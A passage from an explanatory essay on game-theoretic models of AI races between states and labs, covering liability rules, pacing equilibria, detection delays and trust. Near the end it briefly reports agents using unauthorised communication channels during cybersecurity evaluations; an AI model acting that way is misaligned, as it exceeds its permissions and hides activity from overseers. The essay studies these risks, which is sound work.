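Tan concludes that a warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself. It might convince both states that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels out of the calculation. Tan's argument does not cover the possibility that the disaster also convinces them their systems are less likely to be safe. That would lower π and raise the value AGI must have for going first to be worthwhile. In the example, a fall in π from 50% to 25% would raise that value from 20 to 40,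 still below the 60 that AGI is worth there. Tan does expect a warning shot to help if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance by imposing liability.

### When the shared catastrophe cancels

The cancellation depends on disaster being equally likely whoever deploys. Tan's own extension shows this. If the two states' systems have different chances of being safe, and the second mover gets nothing, the advantage of going first becomes

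π(own) × V − I + D × (π(own) − π(rival)).

The formula now includes D again. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium because a state that thinks its own system is safer races partly to save the world from its rival's carelessness. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more reason such a state has to hurry. But the term is negative for a state that thinks its rival is more careful. If the system built by the state in the example has a 50% chance of being safe and the rival's has a 60% chance, the state should let the rival go first once D exceeds 200.

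Timing also matters, because the formulas compare deploying now with a rival deploying now. If holding back gains any time before the rival deploys, both sides continue their safety research and, under Tan's learning function, the rival's system will be safer when deployed. In the example, a year's delay raises the chance of a safe system from 50% to about 65%. With D at 1,000, the state then expects to lose 354 by waiting and 480 by deploying at once. Whenever D is above about 137, it should wait even if it is certain to lose the race. The prospect of a large catastrophe can therefore still deter early deployment, unless the rival is ready to deploy immediately.

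Tan's assumption that both states suffer equally from a catastrophe is harmless, although Tan lists it as a limitation. Each state compares its own two payoffs, both of which include its own loss from a catastrophe, D, so the rival's D doesn't affect the comparison.

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, as in Tan's, the shared harm stops mattering once the rival accelerates, but the RAND model also allows for a careful rival. Tan deliberately leaves out that possibility, arguing that the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is now the default. Tan therefore assumes what the rival will do, although the leader still needs to find that out.

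The risk of catastrophe also still affects a developer's decision if several developers run dangerous systems at the same time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them hope to win. A lab that slows down removes its own contribution to the risk, but not its rivals'. It therefore has some reason for care, but too little, because it counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds.

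Gan measures the pressure to race by how much safety an extra month must bring before a lab will accept the delay. Under a common rule for all labs, the month must lower cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by at least 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, of which 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize. If the prize depended only half as strongly on arriving early, the most dangerous stretch of development would last 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.

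These figures are illustrative, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that labs race at that speed. Even within the model, the contest accounts for between 39% and 91% of the extra risk from racing, depending on whether one removes it before or after the labs' neglect of harm to others.

### Liability for the first mover

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should make AI companies work hard to prevent many ordinary accidents, because a reliable product sells better. Protecting against rare catastrophes does not reliably help sales, so companies in a race neglect it. Liability can make them pay for that neglect.

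In Tan's model, liability works because only the first mover pays it, so it doesn't cancel out when a state compares going first with going second. If the first mover owes an extra sum P when its system proves unsafe, and the second mover receives none of it, going first is better only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)P)/π. In the example with D at 100, a liability of 100 raises this threshold from 20 to 120, the top of the suicide region. A liability of 200 raises it to 220, the value at which deployment starts to benefit the two states combined. Tan's double liability rule therefore sets P at twice the cost of the catastrophe to each state.

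The rule makes the states deploy when a planner would want them to, but it does not make deployment attractive. At a value of 220, the first mover expects to lose 50 after liability, the same as the second mover. The planner also counts only the two racers. If a catastrophe harms others too, twice one racer's loss understates the total harm.

Because no one could collect damages after a world-ending catastrophe, Tan wants developers to post the money before deployment, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. This penalty is stricter than the one in the formula, which the first mover pays only if the system proves unsafe. In the example, forfeiting 100 for certain would have the same effect as a 50% chance of owing 200.

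Tan accepts that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the rule is more useful for disasters that people would survive. A smaller sum still raises the threshold somewhat. However, a state that expects victory to bring total dominance may be willing to forfeit the money. And because the players in the model are sovereign states, someone would need the power to hold their money and keep it if they forfeit it.

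### Two firms deciding when to release

Firms can also release too early when the stakes are less extreme. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models two ordinary firms that can each release an AI system in either of two periods. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe system. If the system is unsafe, it causes a disaster as soon as it is released, and the firm pays L in liability. The firm can then withdraw the system to prevent further harm.

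A firm that waits can run beta tests, which never fail a safe system but may miss an unsafe one. It can also learn about its own system by watching what happens to a rival that released early, because the two systems are built in similar ways. But waiting risks losing market share, since a firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives.

In this example, each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, liability is 1, tests are perfect, the correlation between the systems' safety is 0.8, and both periods count equally. With these values, releasing early loses money on average in the first period. The table gives one firm's expected profit, calculated from the paper's formulas.

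| First mover's later market share | Both wait | Firm goes early alone | Firm waits, rival goes early | Both go early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.250 | 0.190 | 0.210 | 0.200 |
| 70% | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.170 | 0.200 |
| 80% | 0.250 | 0.270 | 0.130 | 0.200 |

At 80%, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 0.200 instead of 0.250. At 70%, they are in an assurance game, and Choi and colleagues describe the outcome where both release early as a race driven by the fear of missing out. This race arises partly because two firms that release early split the market, and with it the expected loss, so each expects to lose less than if it released early alone. At 60%, waiting is always better.

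Much therefore depends on how large the first mover's advantage is. Choi and his co-authors point to user data that improves a model, AI systems that speed up work on their successors, and customers who find it costly to switch, but they acknowledge research suggesting that the data advantage is sometimes weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. This supports the idea that delay hurts a leader, but the leader would also need to know how much.

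When tests are good, similarity between two firms' systems makes a race more likely. If one firm's system is safe, the other's probably is too, so each expects a competitor later and gains more by getting established first. When tests are poor, similarity can have the opposite effect, because each firm would rather let the other release first and see what happens. Both may then wait, even though their joint profits would be higher if at least one released early. Choi and his co-authors call this insufficient entry. It is a failure for the firms, but society is better off if both wait, provided that a disaster would do society great harm and later payoffs do not count for much more than earlier ones.

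In this model, unlike in Tan's, a higher risk that the system is unsafe also discourages early release, because a firm that releases an unsafe system is liable for it and a rival that waited is not. If liability equals one period's profit, neither firm releases early once the chance of an unsafe system exceeds about 73%, however large the first mover's advantage.

The paper's first remedy is to set liability at D/(1 + C), where D is the harm to society and C is the benefit to consumers, both measured against a profit of 1. If consumers gain three times as much as the firm, liability should be a quarter of the harm. This looks lenient beside Tan's rule, but firms do not receive the benefits to consumers, so full liability would make them too cautious even without a rival. The formula aligns the firms' joint interest with society's but does not address the race between them. For that, Choi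 and his co-authors suggest supporting open models and giving academic researchers access to computing power and data, which would reduce the first mover's advantage and make systems less alike. Where that is not enough, they favour direct regulation of risky releases, with the EU AI Act as their example.

Higher liability could also stop the race directly. In the example with an 80% share, raising liability from 1 to about 1.26 would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. But liability high enough to stop a race might block worthwhile releases elsewhere.

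### What separates these races from those in which leaders wait

Tan's model assumes that the players start level, and Tan agrees that a real gap would change the result. A leader that could verify that its rival was far from a usable system would wait, even inside the suicide region. The danger would return near the end, when the rival might see that the leader was about to succeed and deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

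Tan assumes that the winner takes everything at the tie. Sharing the prize would weaken the race, and Tan suggests a windfall clause, an advance agreement to divide the gains from AGI. But the division has to be nearly equal. In the example with D at 100, promising the second mover 25% raises the threshold for going first only from 20 to 40, and raising it to the planner's 220 takes a promise of about 45%. Winner-takes-all stakes are not enough to explain the result, because *Safety Not Guaranteed* has them too and its leader sometimes waits. On that model's scale, and ignoring the cost of deploying, the states in Tan's example have an enmity of 0.375 when a catastrophe costs 100 and less than 0.06 when it costs 1,000. Such low enmity would favour restraint in *Safety Not Guaranteed* but has no effect in Tan's model.

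Tan's game also consists of a single irreversible release, so a state that holds back has no later turn if its rival deploys. The firms in the Toulouse model still race even though they can withdraw an unsafe system, so early release does not depend on irreversibility. But they cannot adjust their pace as a rival comes closer, whereas the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pause and resume.

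Neither Tan's states nor the Toulouse firms have a weaker version to deploy at a tie. If the rival in Tan's example had one with only a 5% chance of catastrophe and was expected to use it, the expected loss from coming second, with D at 100, would fall from 50 to 5. A state that could deploy only its riskier system, at an expected loss of 30, would then rather let the rival win.

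## A model in which the leader pauses until its rival draws level

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when self-interest alone would keep two firms at a safe pace if each can slow down, watch its rival and speed up again. In some equilibria, the leader slows down and lets the laggard draw level because it expects both firms to be careful from then on.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

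Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Its capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds, so one unit of capability is a year's work at full speed. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, X, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. It represents the state of AI safety research or how well institutions have prepared.

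The danger depends on D, the distance of the frontier above the threshold. The hazard λ is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it has not struck already:

λ(D) = 0 if D is zero or less

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D is above zero.

Here λ₀ is the jump in risk when a firm crosses the threshold, and φ(D) is any further risk that grows with distance above it. A firm that develops exactly along the threshold runs no risk. A firm above it remains in danger even while it pauses, because its existing system is still unsafe until the threshold reaches that system's level. The laggard adds no risk, however fast it works.

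Firm i, whose rival is firm j, earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. A disaster ends all profits permanently. Each firm maximises its expected total profit, discounted at rate r, which must exceed α − β to keep the total finite.

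### The pacing strategy

The central strategy in the paper depends only on where the two firms and the threshold stand:

- The laggard races until it catches up.
- The leader races to a distance above the threshold that it chooses, possibly zero, and then pauses until either the laggard or the threshold catches up. If the threshold arrives first, the leader moves along it at speed g while the laggard keeps closing the gap.
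- Tied firms race if they are below the threshold and move along it at speed g once they reach it. If they are moderately above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race.

The leader's initial sprint makes sense only if the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, so that the first steps past it are fairly safe. If the hazard is the same at every distance, a leader that is going to pause does best to pause immediately.

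Tied firms keep to the threshold because neither can pull ahead. Under this strategy, a laggard always races, so if one firm speeds up, the other matches it at once. The firm that speeds up in effect sets the speed for both, and it gains only if racing together is worth more than pacing together.

### When pacing together is worth more

Suppose that r = 0.10, α − β = 0.06 and g = 0.5, and that the hazard is constant above the threshold. The firms start level and exactly on the threshold. Measured in years of current profit, the two joint outcomes are worth

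pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.07, or about 14.3

racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.04 + λ).

Joint pacing is worth more than racing once the hazard exceeds 0.03 a year. Racing makes profits grow by 6% a year instead of 3%, and a hazard of 0.03 cancels the extra growth. Racing is worth 16.7 at a hazard of 0.02 and 12.5 at 0.04.

These sums compare only the joint values, so they show which outcome the firms would choose if they had to move together. The full equilibrium test also requires checking whether either firm could gain, from any position, by changing its own speed. That test needs α and β separately, not just their difference.

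Even in the simple comparison, both profit-seeking firms would rather race when the constant hazard is just below 0.03 a year, which adds up to a 26% chance of disaster within ten years.

### The three regions

The equilibrium test has two cutoffs. The last column of the table applies them to the example with α = 0.10 and β = 0.04.

| Hazard | Both firms always race | Both firms follow the pacing strategy | Range in the example |
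|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium | Below 0.03 |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium | Above 0.05 |

If the hazard varies with distance, the test uses the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give joint racing from the threshold the same value as the varying hazard does.

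The lower cutoff matches the joint comparison because a firm can secure at least the value of joint racing by racing forever, whatever its rival does. The rival can't go faster, so the firm's profits and the risk are at worst what they would be if both raced. Therefore, when joint racing is worth more than pacing, no Markov equilibrium can hold the firms to the threshold.

The upper cutoff reflects the growth a leader gives up by slowing down when its rival will race regardless. Moving from full speed to speed g always reduces the growth a firm gets from its own progress by (1 − g)α. If the rival slows too, the firm avoids some of the harm from the rival's progress, and its net loss is only (1 − g)(α − β). In the middle region, escaping the hazard is worth the smaller loss but not the larger one, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The region's width is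 (1 − g)β, so it is wider the more a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits.

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, as in an assurance game. But a tied firm that slows down alone doesn't initially reduce the danger, because its rival's system then becomes the frontier.

### Why expected pacing at the tie supports the pause

This example uses a hazard of 0.04, in the middle of the range where both equilibria exist. The leader is at the threshold and a year's work ahead of the laggard. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, the laggard needs two years to catch up. The table shows the value to the leader in years of its current profit, calculated from the paper's formulas.

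| Leader's choice | Expects pacing at the tie | Expects racing at the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Slows until the laggard catches up | 13.8 | 12.3 |
| Races throughout | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The second row is the same in both columns because a laggard can't catch a leader that never slows. The leader does better by giving up its lead if the tie will lead to pacing. If the tie will lead to racing, the two safe years the leader gains are worth less than the lead it loses. Fudenberg and Koh show the same result with other numbers, where slowing down against a committed racer gives the leader a payoff of 0.3396 and racing immediately gives it 0.3448.

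This leader loses about 0.2 years of profit if it is wrong about the rival and gains about 1.3 if it is right. A leader would therefore need to be only about 15% confident of pacing at the tie for a pause to be worthwhile, although the firms in the model have no doubts about this. The leader in the worked example from *Safety Not Guaranteed* had to be 94% confident. The difference comes partly from the choice of numbers and partly from the rules. Here, a leader that is wrong about its rival can start racing again from an equal position, whereas a reckless rival in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can win outright or cause a disaster with its next deployment.

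The leader also has a different reason to wait than in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where it hopes to make its system safe before the laggard catches up. Here, the leader accepts slower growth now because the race will end when the firms are level. If the laggard raced forever without catching up, slowing down would be worth only 11.1 to the leader, compared with 12.5 for racing.

A larger lead therefore makes the leader less willing to slow down. With a four-year gap, the tie is eight years away and the leader needs to be about 82% confident of pacing at the tie. Beyond a gap of about 4.6 years, it races even if it is certain of pacing then. The leader slows down regardless of the size of its lead only if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. The laggard has a reason to hurry, since catching up more slowly would make the leader less willing to wait.

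Firms can also wait too long to pause. At a hazard of 0.04, tied firms above the threshold will pause if the threshold can reach them within about two years. If it would take longer, the danger and lost growth during the wait outweigh the safety at the end, so they race permanently. Two firms that raced together from the threshold would pass this point after about two years, and they would keep racing even if they then learned that both preferred caution.

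### Threats, turns and faster safety work

In the pacing strategy, firms respond only to current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms respond to past behavior, which makes threats possible. Both firms can pace until one departs from the threshold, then race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But it sustains permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold only if both firms value pacing at least as much as racing, which is the same condition as without threats.

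When r + λ is below α and the hazard is in the middle region, memory also makes possible an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing, each waiting while the other races. Both earn more than they would from pacing but accept a risk of disaster, so firms that cooperate to raise profits may settle on a pattern that is less safe than pacing.

A tied firm's pause can still do some good when its rival doesn't promise to match it. The rival takes the lead and controls the danger, but a disaster would ruin it too. Fudenberg and Koh use this shared interest in avoiding disaster to calculate a minimum payoff each firm can expect in any equilibrium, and from that an upper limit on the risk of disaster by any given date. Their proof requires g above one half and r above α, conditions the example does not meet.

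Safety work that raises the threshold faster makes firms more willing to pace, because they give up less speed by staying on it. In the example with a hazard of 0.04, raising g from 0.5 to just above 0.6 would eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms always race. Work that reduces the hazard above the threshold makes firms less willing to pace. Cutting the hazard from 0.04 to 0.02 would remove the pacing equilibrium, and firms that had been pacing without risk would race, with an 18% chance of disaster within ten years. This is another case of risk compensation, though a smaller hazard still helps if the firms were going to race anyway.

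Fast safety work does not always prevent racing in the model. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the firms' distance past the safety threshold, a racing equilibrium can survive even when the threshold moves almost as fast as the firms. The gap then widens so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

### How hidden progress weakens restraint

The reasoning about ties assumes that a firm sees its rival speed up and responds at once. Real developers use new models internally before outsiders see them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag, L, the time between when a firm has a capability internally and when deployment makes it visible. In this version, a new capability brings neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys it.

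Suppose both firms have promised to pace, and one secretly races. Its rival does not notice for a time L and continues at speed g. When the faster systems appear, the rival starts racing, but the cheat is already ahead by L(1 − g). Since neither firm can exceed full speed, the lead lasts as long as the cheat keeps racing. With g = 0.5, a six-month lag gives the cheat a three-month lead.

Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, if the hazard also stays below the upper one at every distance, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. The next table uses the paper's condition to give that maximum at a hazard of 0.04. It keeps α − β at 0.06, so the joint values of pacing and racing are the same in every row.

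| Harm from a rival's progress (β) | Gain from own progress (α) | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 9.3 years |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 3.0 years |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 6.5 months |

Secrecy matters little when a lead brings only modest extra profit, but a lag of several months can be enough to end restraint when a lead takes many customers from the rival. Secrecy also matters more near the lower cutoff, where pacing is only slightly better than racing. With β at 0.04, reducing the hazard from 0.04 to 0.031 shortens the longest tolerable lag from 9.3 years to about nine months.

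A firm can therefore gain by committing to reveal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a developer and track its internal research, and name the research organisation METR as a candidate. During the calls for slower development in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted a proposal to give evaluators employee-like access, as Business Standard reported in *From AI race to AI brakes*. In the model, such access helps only if the rival learns the evaluators' findings soon enough to respond. A confidential safety report would not change the lag. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, openness made disaster more likely. The teams in that model choose only once, so disclosure can't deter a rival from speeding up later.

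Labs could go further than revealing their progress and publish the research itself. Gan calculates that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace that a common rule would set, because no lab could get ahead and each would feel the full effect of its research on the shared risk. Delays in publishing would let labs get ahead again, and labs might keep some findings private. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

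The assumption that a hidden system is harmless is doubtful. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had used unauthorised communication channels during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Business Standard. If internal systems can cause a disaster, racing in secret becomes less attractive to a firm, but its rival may also face a danger it can't see.

### What the model leaves out

For a leader deciding whether to wait, the model's most important omission is a finish line. Profits in the model change gradually with capability, and no level of capability lets one firm win for good. The two states in Tan's model face a single decisive deployment, so neither would calmly let the other draw level. Gan measures how much a prize can matter. If speed no longer affected who won it, the three labs in his model would take 55 months instead of 18 over the most dangerous stretch of development,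 and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. The case for letting a rival catch up is therefore strongest while the market will still have room for both firms afterwards.

The firms in the model also ignore harm to everyone else, because a disaster costs them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms counted some of that harm. If each firm in the example had to pay ten years of its current profits when disaster struck, the hazard at which joint pacing becomes better would fall from 0.03 to about 0.018. Between those two levels, firms might well pace under liability and race without it.

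With more than two firms, the leader needs every rival within reach to be careful at the tie. If it gives each of three such rivals an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all three will be is only 51%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and finds that splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to make them worse off, as the states in Tan's model do.

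Gan finds the same direction with separate labs that each keep their own computing power:

| Number of racing labs | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| Four | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In these figures, adding labs doesn't change the total hazard at any given research share, so the increase comes entirely from the labs' behaviour. If each extra lab added its own hazard instead, individual labs might slow down, but Gan still finds a higher total risk for up to five labs.

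Having more rivals also makes it harder to predict how they will respond to restraint. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a company in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the number of labs and the size of the prize. With two labs, a small slowdown by one leads the other to slow as well. With three, the others slow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without winning it, and they speed up if it is worth less. With four, the threshold rises to eight times. The leader's pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model may therefore depend on there being only one rival to reassure.

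The model assumes that safety progress moves at a fixed speed, but developers that pause could move staff and computing power into safety research. They would then reach the threshold sooner, making a pause more valuable. However, reaching the threshold protects both firms, so each would be tempted to leave that research to the other.

More safety effort can also change how fast labs go. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. It would fall to about 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on research. Faster safety progress makes each step less dangerous in Gan's model, and labs use some of that gain to go faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress instead encourages restraint, because it raises the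 speed at which firms can develop without risk.

The timing of safety work may also matter. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that the best plan in its baseline puts safety ahead of serving customers early on. While a lab can still adjust both, the ratio of safety spending to customer use should fall by at least 10% a month. The order would reverse only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises by the same amount every year, so starting early has no added benefit in their model.

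In the model, both firms also know exactly where the threshold lies. If two developers disagreed about where it was, one could believe it was pacing while the other saw a breach and began to race. The leader also knows which strategy its rival follows, and it can undo a pause that turns out badly. Fudenberg and Koh drop both of these assumptions in *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is irreversible and a rival may never stop.

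## When the leader doubts that its rival will ever stop

In the pacing model, a firm that pauses can return to full speed as soon as its rival misbehaves, but a firm that has disbanded its research teams and given up its data centres may be unable to. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, therefore treat stopping as final. The paper opens with two remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The figures below come from the working paper's August 2026 version; MIT's *Working Papers* page lists a newer one dated November.

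### Where firms stop when they can see each other

In this model, two firms start level and develop at the same fixed speed until they stop, so whichever stops first falls behind. As in the pacing model, each firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has got. But here the danger comes from developing systems, not from running them, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

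If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the technology always ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop. A firm with a competitor has at least as much reason to continue, because in the model a rival's progress never reduces the percentage by which further work raises a firm's profit. The upper limit is where a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stood still forever.

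The upper limit depends on what a firm does when it sees its rival stop. Going on alone would give it a growing lead with no response from the rival, which is the best prospect further development can offer. If the danger outweighs even that, the firm stops too. Its rival can foresee this, so at the upper limit either firm can stop without fear that the other will leave it behind, and the two stop together. Below that limit, a firm that sees its rival stop goes on for a while and stops later. The argument for the upper limit also works with more than two firms.

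These limits can still allow a great deal of danger. In one of the paper's examples, two firms compete for market share, and the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about half each year. When the firms are level, further work raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 a year, so the hazard reaches the upper limit at 0.8, after about 3.5 years. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop, after about 1.9 years. By the same formulas, the chance that disaster has already struck is 44% at the lower limit and 78% at the upper one. Perfect information ensures that these firms stop, but they may stop much later than anyone else would want.

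### Each firm wants to stop second

Suppose now that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. The speed of detection, ω, is the yearly rate at which the news arrives, so the average delay is 1/ω years. Until the news arrives, a firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped.

The delay hurts the firm that stops first because its rival keeps developing. The rival's progress reduces that firm's profit while its own technology stands still, and the risk of disaster continues. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and a disaster is then certain to happen eventually.

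Fudenberg and Koh calculate this for the same profit function as in the pacing model, where a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's lowers it at rate β. The hazard λ is constant and higher than α, so both firms would like to stop immediately if they could stop together. Racing forever is an equilibrium if ω is below rα/(λ − α + β), where r is the discount rate. With the paper's numbers (r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1), the threshold is 1/15, or an average delay of 15 years. These numbers break the paper's condition that r exceed α − β, but the hazard is high enough to keep every value used here finite. A hazard of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster within a year, which is extreme, but even with the hazard just above α the threshold would be a delay of about five years. A delay of some months is therefore unlikely to keep two firms racing if each is sure of the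 other's good sense.

Each firm wants both to stop, but it would rather stop second, after seeing the other do so, because it then keeps the more advanced technology. Economists call this a war of attrition. Faster detection reduces the gain from stopping second, which is only what the firm can earn before it learns that the other has stopped. That gain is worth about (α + β)/(rω) years of current profit, while each year in which both keep racing costs (λ − α + β)/r. With the paper's numbers, the gain is about equal to the cost of both racing for one average detection delay.

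Fudenberg and Koh use this to show that, once detection is fast enough, the firms' expected overshoot of the upper limit is at most of order 1/ω. Roughly, if news travels ten times as fast, the possible overshoot is a tenth as large. However, the constant in this bound is large. With the paper's numbers, the formula allows an expected overshoot of up to 16 days when the average delay is one day, and it gives no guarantee when the average delay is more than 19 days. The true overshoot may be much smaller.

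Delay thus causes a different problem here than in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a longer deployment lag tempts a firm to build a hidden lead.

### A rival that may never stop

So far, each firm has known that the other would respond rationally. In the last part of the paper, either firm may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a firm that thought the risk was imaginary would behave the same way. They called a firm's belief that its rival is rational "trust" in a July version of the paper and "perceived rationality" in August.

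The table shows the value of each course to a rational firm, in years of its current profit. It uses the paper's numbers with an average detection delay of two years.

| Course of action | Rational rival | Rival that never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Race for ever | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stop first, and hope the rival stops when it finds out | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Stop on a date when a rational rival also stops | 10.00 | 0.74 |
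| Race past that date until news comes that the rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |

If the rival never stops, stopping lowers the firm's payoff from 1.18 to 0.74, a loss of 0.44. Stopping can't prevent a disaster in this case, because the rival's work will eventually cause one. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the rival is rational makes up for the loss.

If there is a common stopping date, the firm compares stopping then with waiting for confirmation. Stopping on time is worth 4.55 more if the rival is rational, so the firm should stop if the odds that its rival is rational are above 0.44/4.55, or about 0.096, a probability of 8.7%. If there is no common date and one firm has to stop first, the gain from a rational rival's response is only 2.07, so the odds must exceed 0.44/2.07, or about 0.211, a probability of 17.4%. These two thresholds define three zones of trust.

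| Probability that the rival is rational | Which equilibria exist |
|---|---|
| Low: below 8.7% | Both firms race for ever in every equilibrium |
| Middle: 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once, or both may race for ever |
| High: above 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once, and racing for ever is unlikely if both are rational |

In the high zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the upper threshold divided by the actual odds. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is rational, the odds are 1, and the chance of racing forever is at most 0.211², or about 4%.

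The middle zone is the assurance game again. Two firms there can stop together if each expects the other to stop, but neither would risk stopping first. A leader expecting a tie in this zone would need to know both that its rival is probably sensible and that the rival expects a stop.

The thresholds are low because the hazard is so high that racing for ever is worth little more than one year's profit, which makes even a small chance of a shared stop worth taking. The next table covers a milder case, with a hazard of 0.12 a year and the profit figures from the previous section's example (r = 0.10, α = 0.10 and β = 0.04). It gives the minimum probability that the rival is rational at which a firm would stop first, calculated from the paper's formulas.

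| Average detection delay | Hazard of 1 a year | Hazard of 0.12 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 39% |
| Six months | 8% | 44% |
| One year | 11% | 49% |
| Three years | 24% | 70% |

With the lower hazard, a firm that could see into its rival's laboratory in real time would still need to be at least 39% sure that the rival would follow if it stopped. Faster detection doesn't help if the rival would see the firm stop and continue anyway.

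The assumption that danger ends when both firms stop also lowers these figures. If the systems they had already built carried a risk of 0.1 a year, stopping together would be worth 5 years of profit instead of 10 in the paper's example. The probability needed with immediate detection would then rise from about 5% to about 10%. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider risks that persist after stopping, and they leave restarting to future work. A firm that could restart would lose less by trusting the wrong rival, but its rival would also have less reason to believe the stop would last.

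### Why faster detection can first prevent a stop and then restore it

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and neither firm stops if both wait.

To illustrate this, the paper sets the odds that the rival is rational at 0.09 (a probability of about 8.3%) and keeps the original hazard of 1.

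| Average detection delay | What firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Stop together on a common date, or race for ever |
| About 7 months to 2.3 years | Only race for ever |
| Less than about 7 months | Stop, because going first is now worthwhile |

With a delay of 2.3 years, a firm that waits for proof gets about 5.1 if its rival has stopped, which is far enough below 10 to make the firm stop on time. As the delay shrinks to 7 months, the value of waiting rises to 7.9, so the firm would rather wait. The value of going first also rises, from 3.0 to 6.0, but going first becomes worthwhile only at the end of that range. Cutting the delay from three years to one would therefore remove the only equilibrium in which these firms stop, and a further cut to six months would bring one back.

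The reversal has limited scope. In the paper's example, it affects only firms that put the probability of a rational rival between about 7% and 12%. Once the average delay falls below about 13 months, the middle zone disappears and faster detection can only help. With the hazard of 0.12, the reversal affects much more trusting firms, which put that probability between about 66% and 81%, but it ends once the delay falls below about four years. If developers usually learn of each other's decisions within months, faster detection should help, at least in cases like these.

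The model also assumes that both firms detect each other's actions equally quickly, but the two detection speeds have different effects. The value of stopping first depends on how quickly the rival notices, while the temptation to wait depends on how quickly the firm can notice what its rival has done. A leader willing to stop first should therefore care most about making its stop visible. After an irreversible stop, it has no further decision to make, so a better view of its rival would no longer help it.

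### Showing how far along one is

Developers reveal their capabilities, by publishing test results or demonstrating a system, more often than they reveal their conduct, such as whether they have stopped. The effect of revealing capabilities depends on how close the race is.

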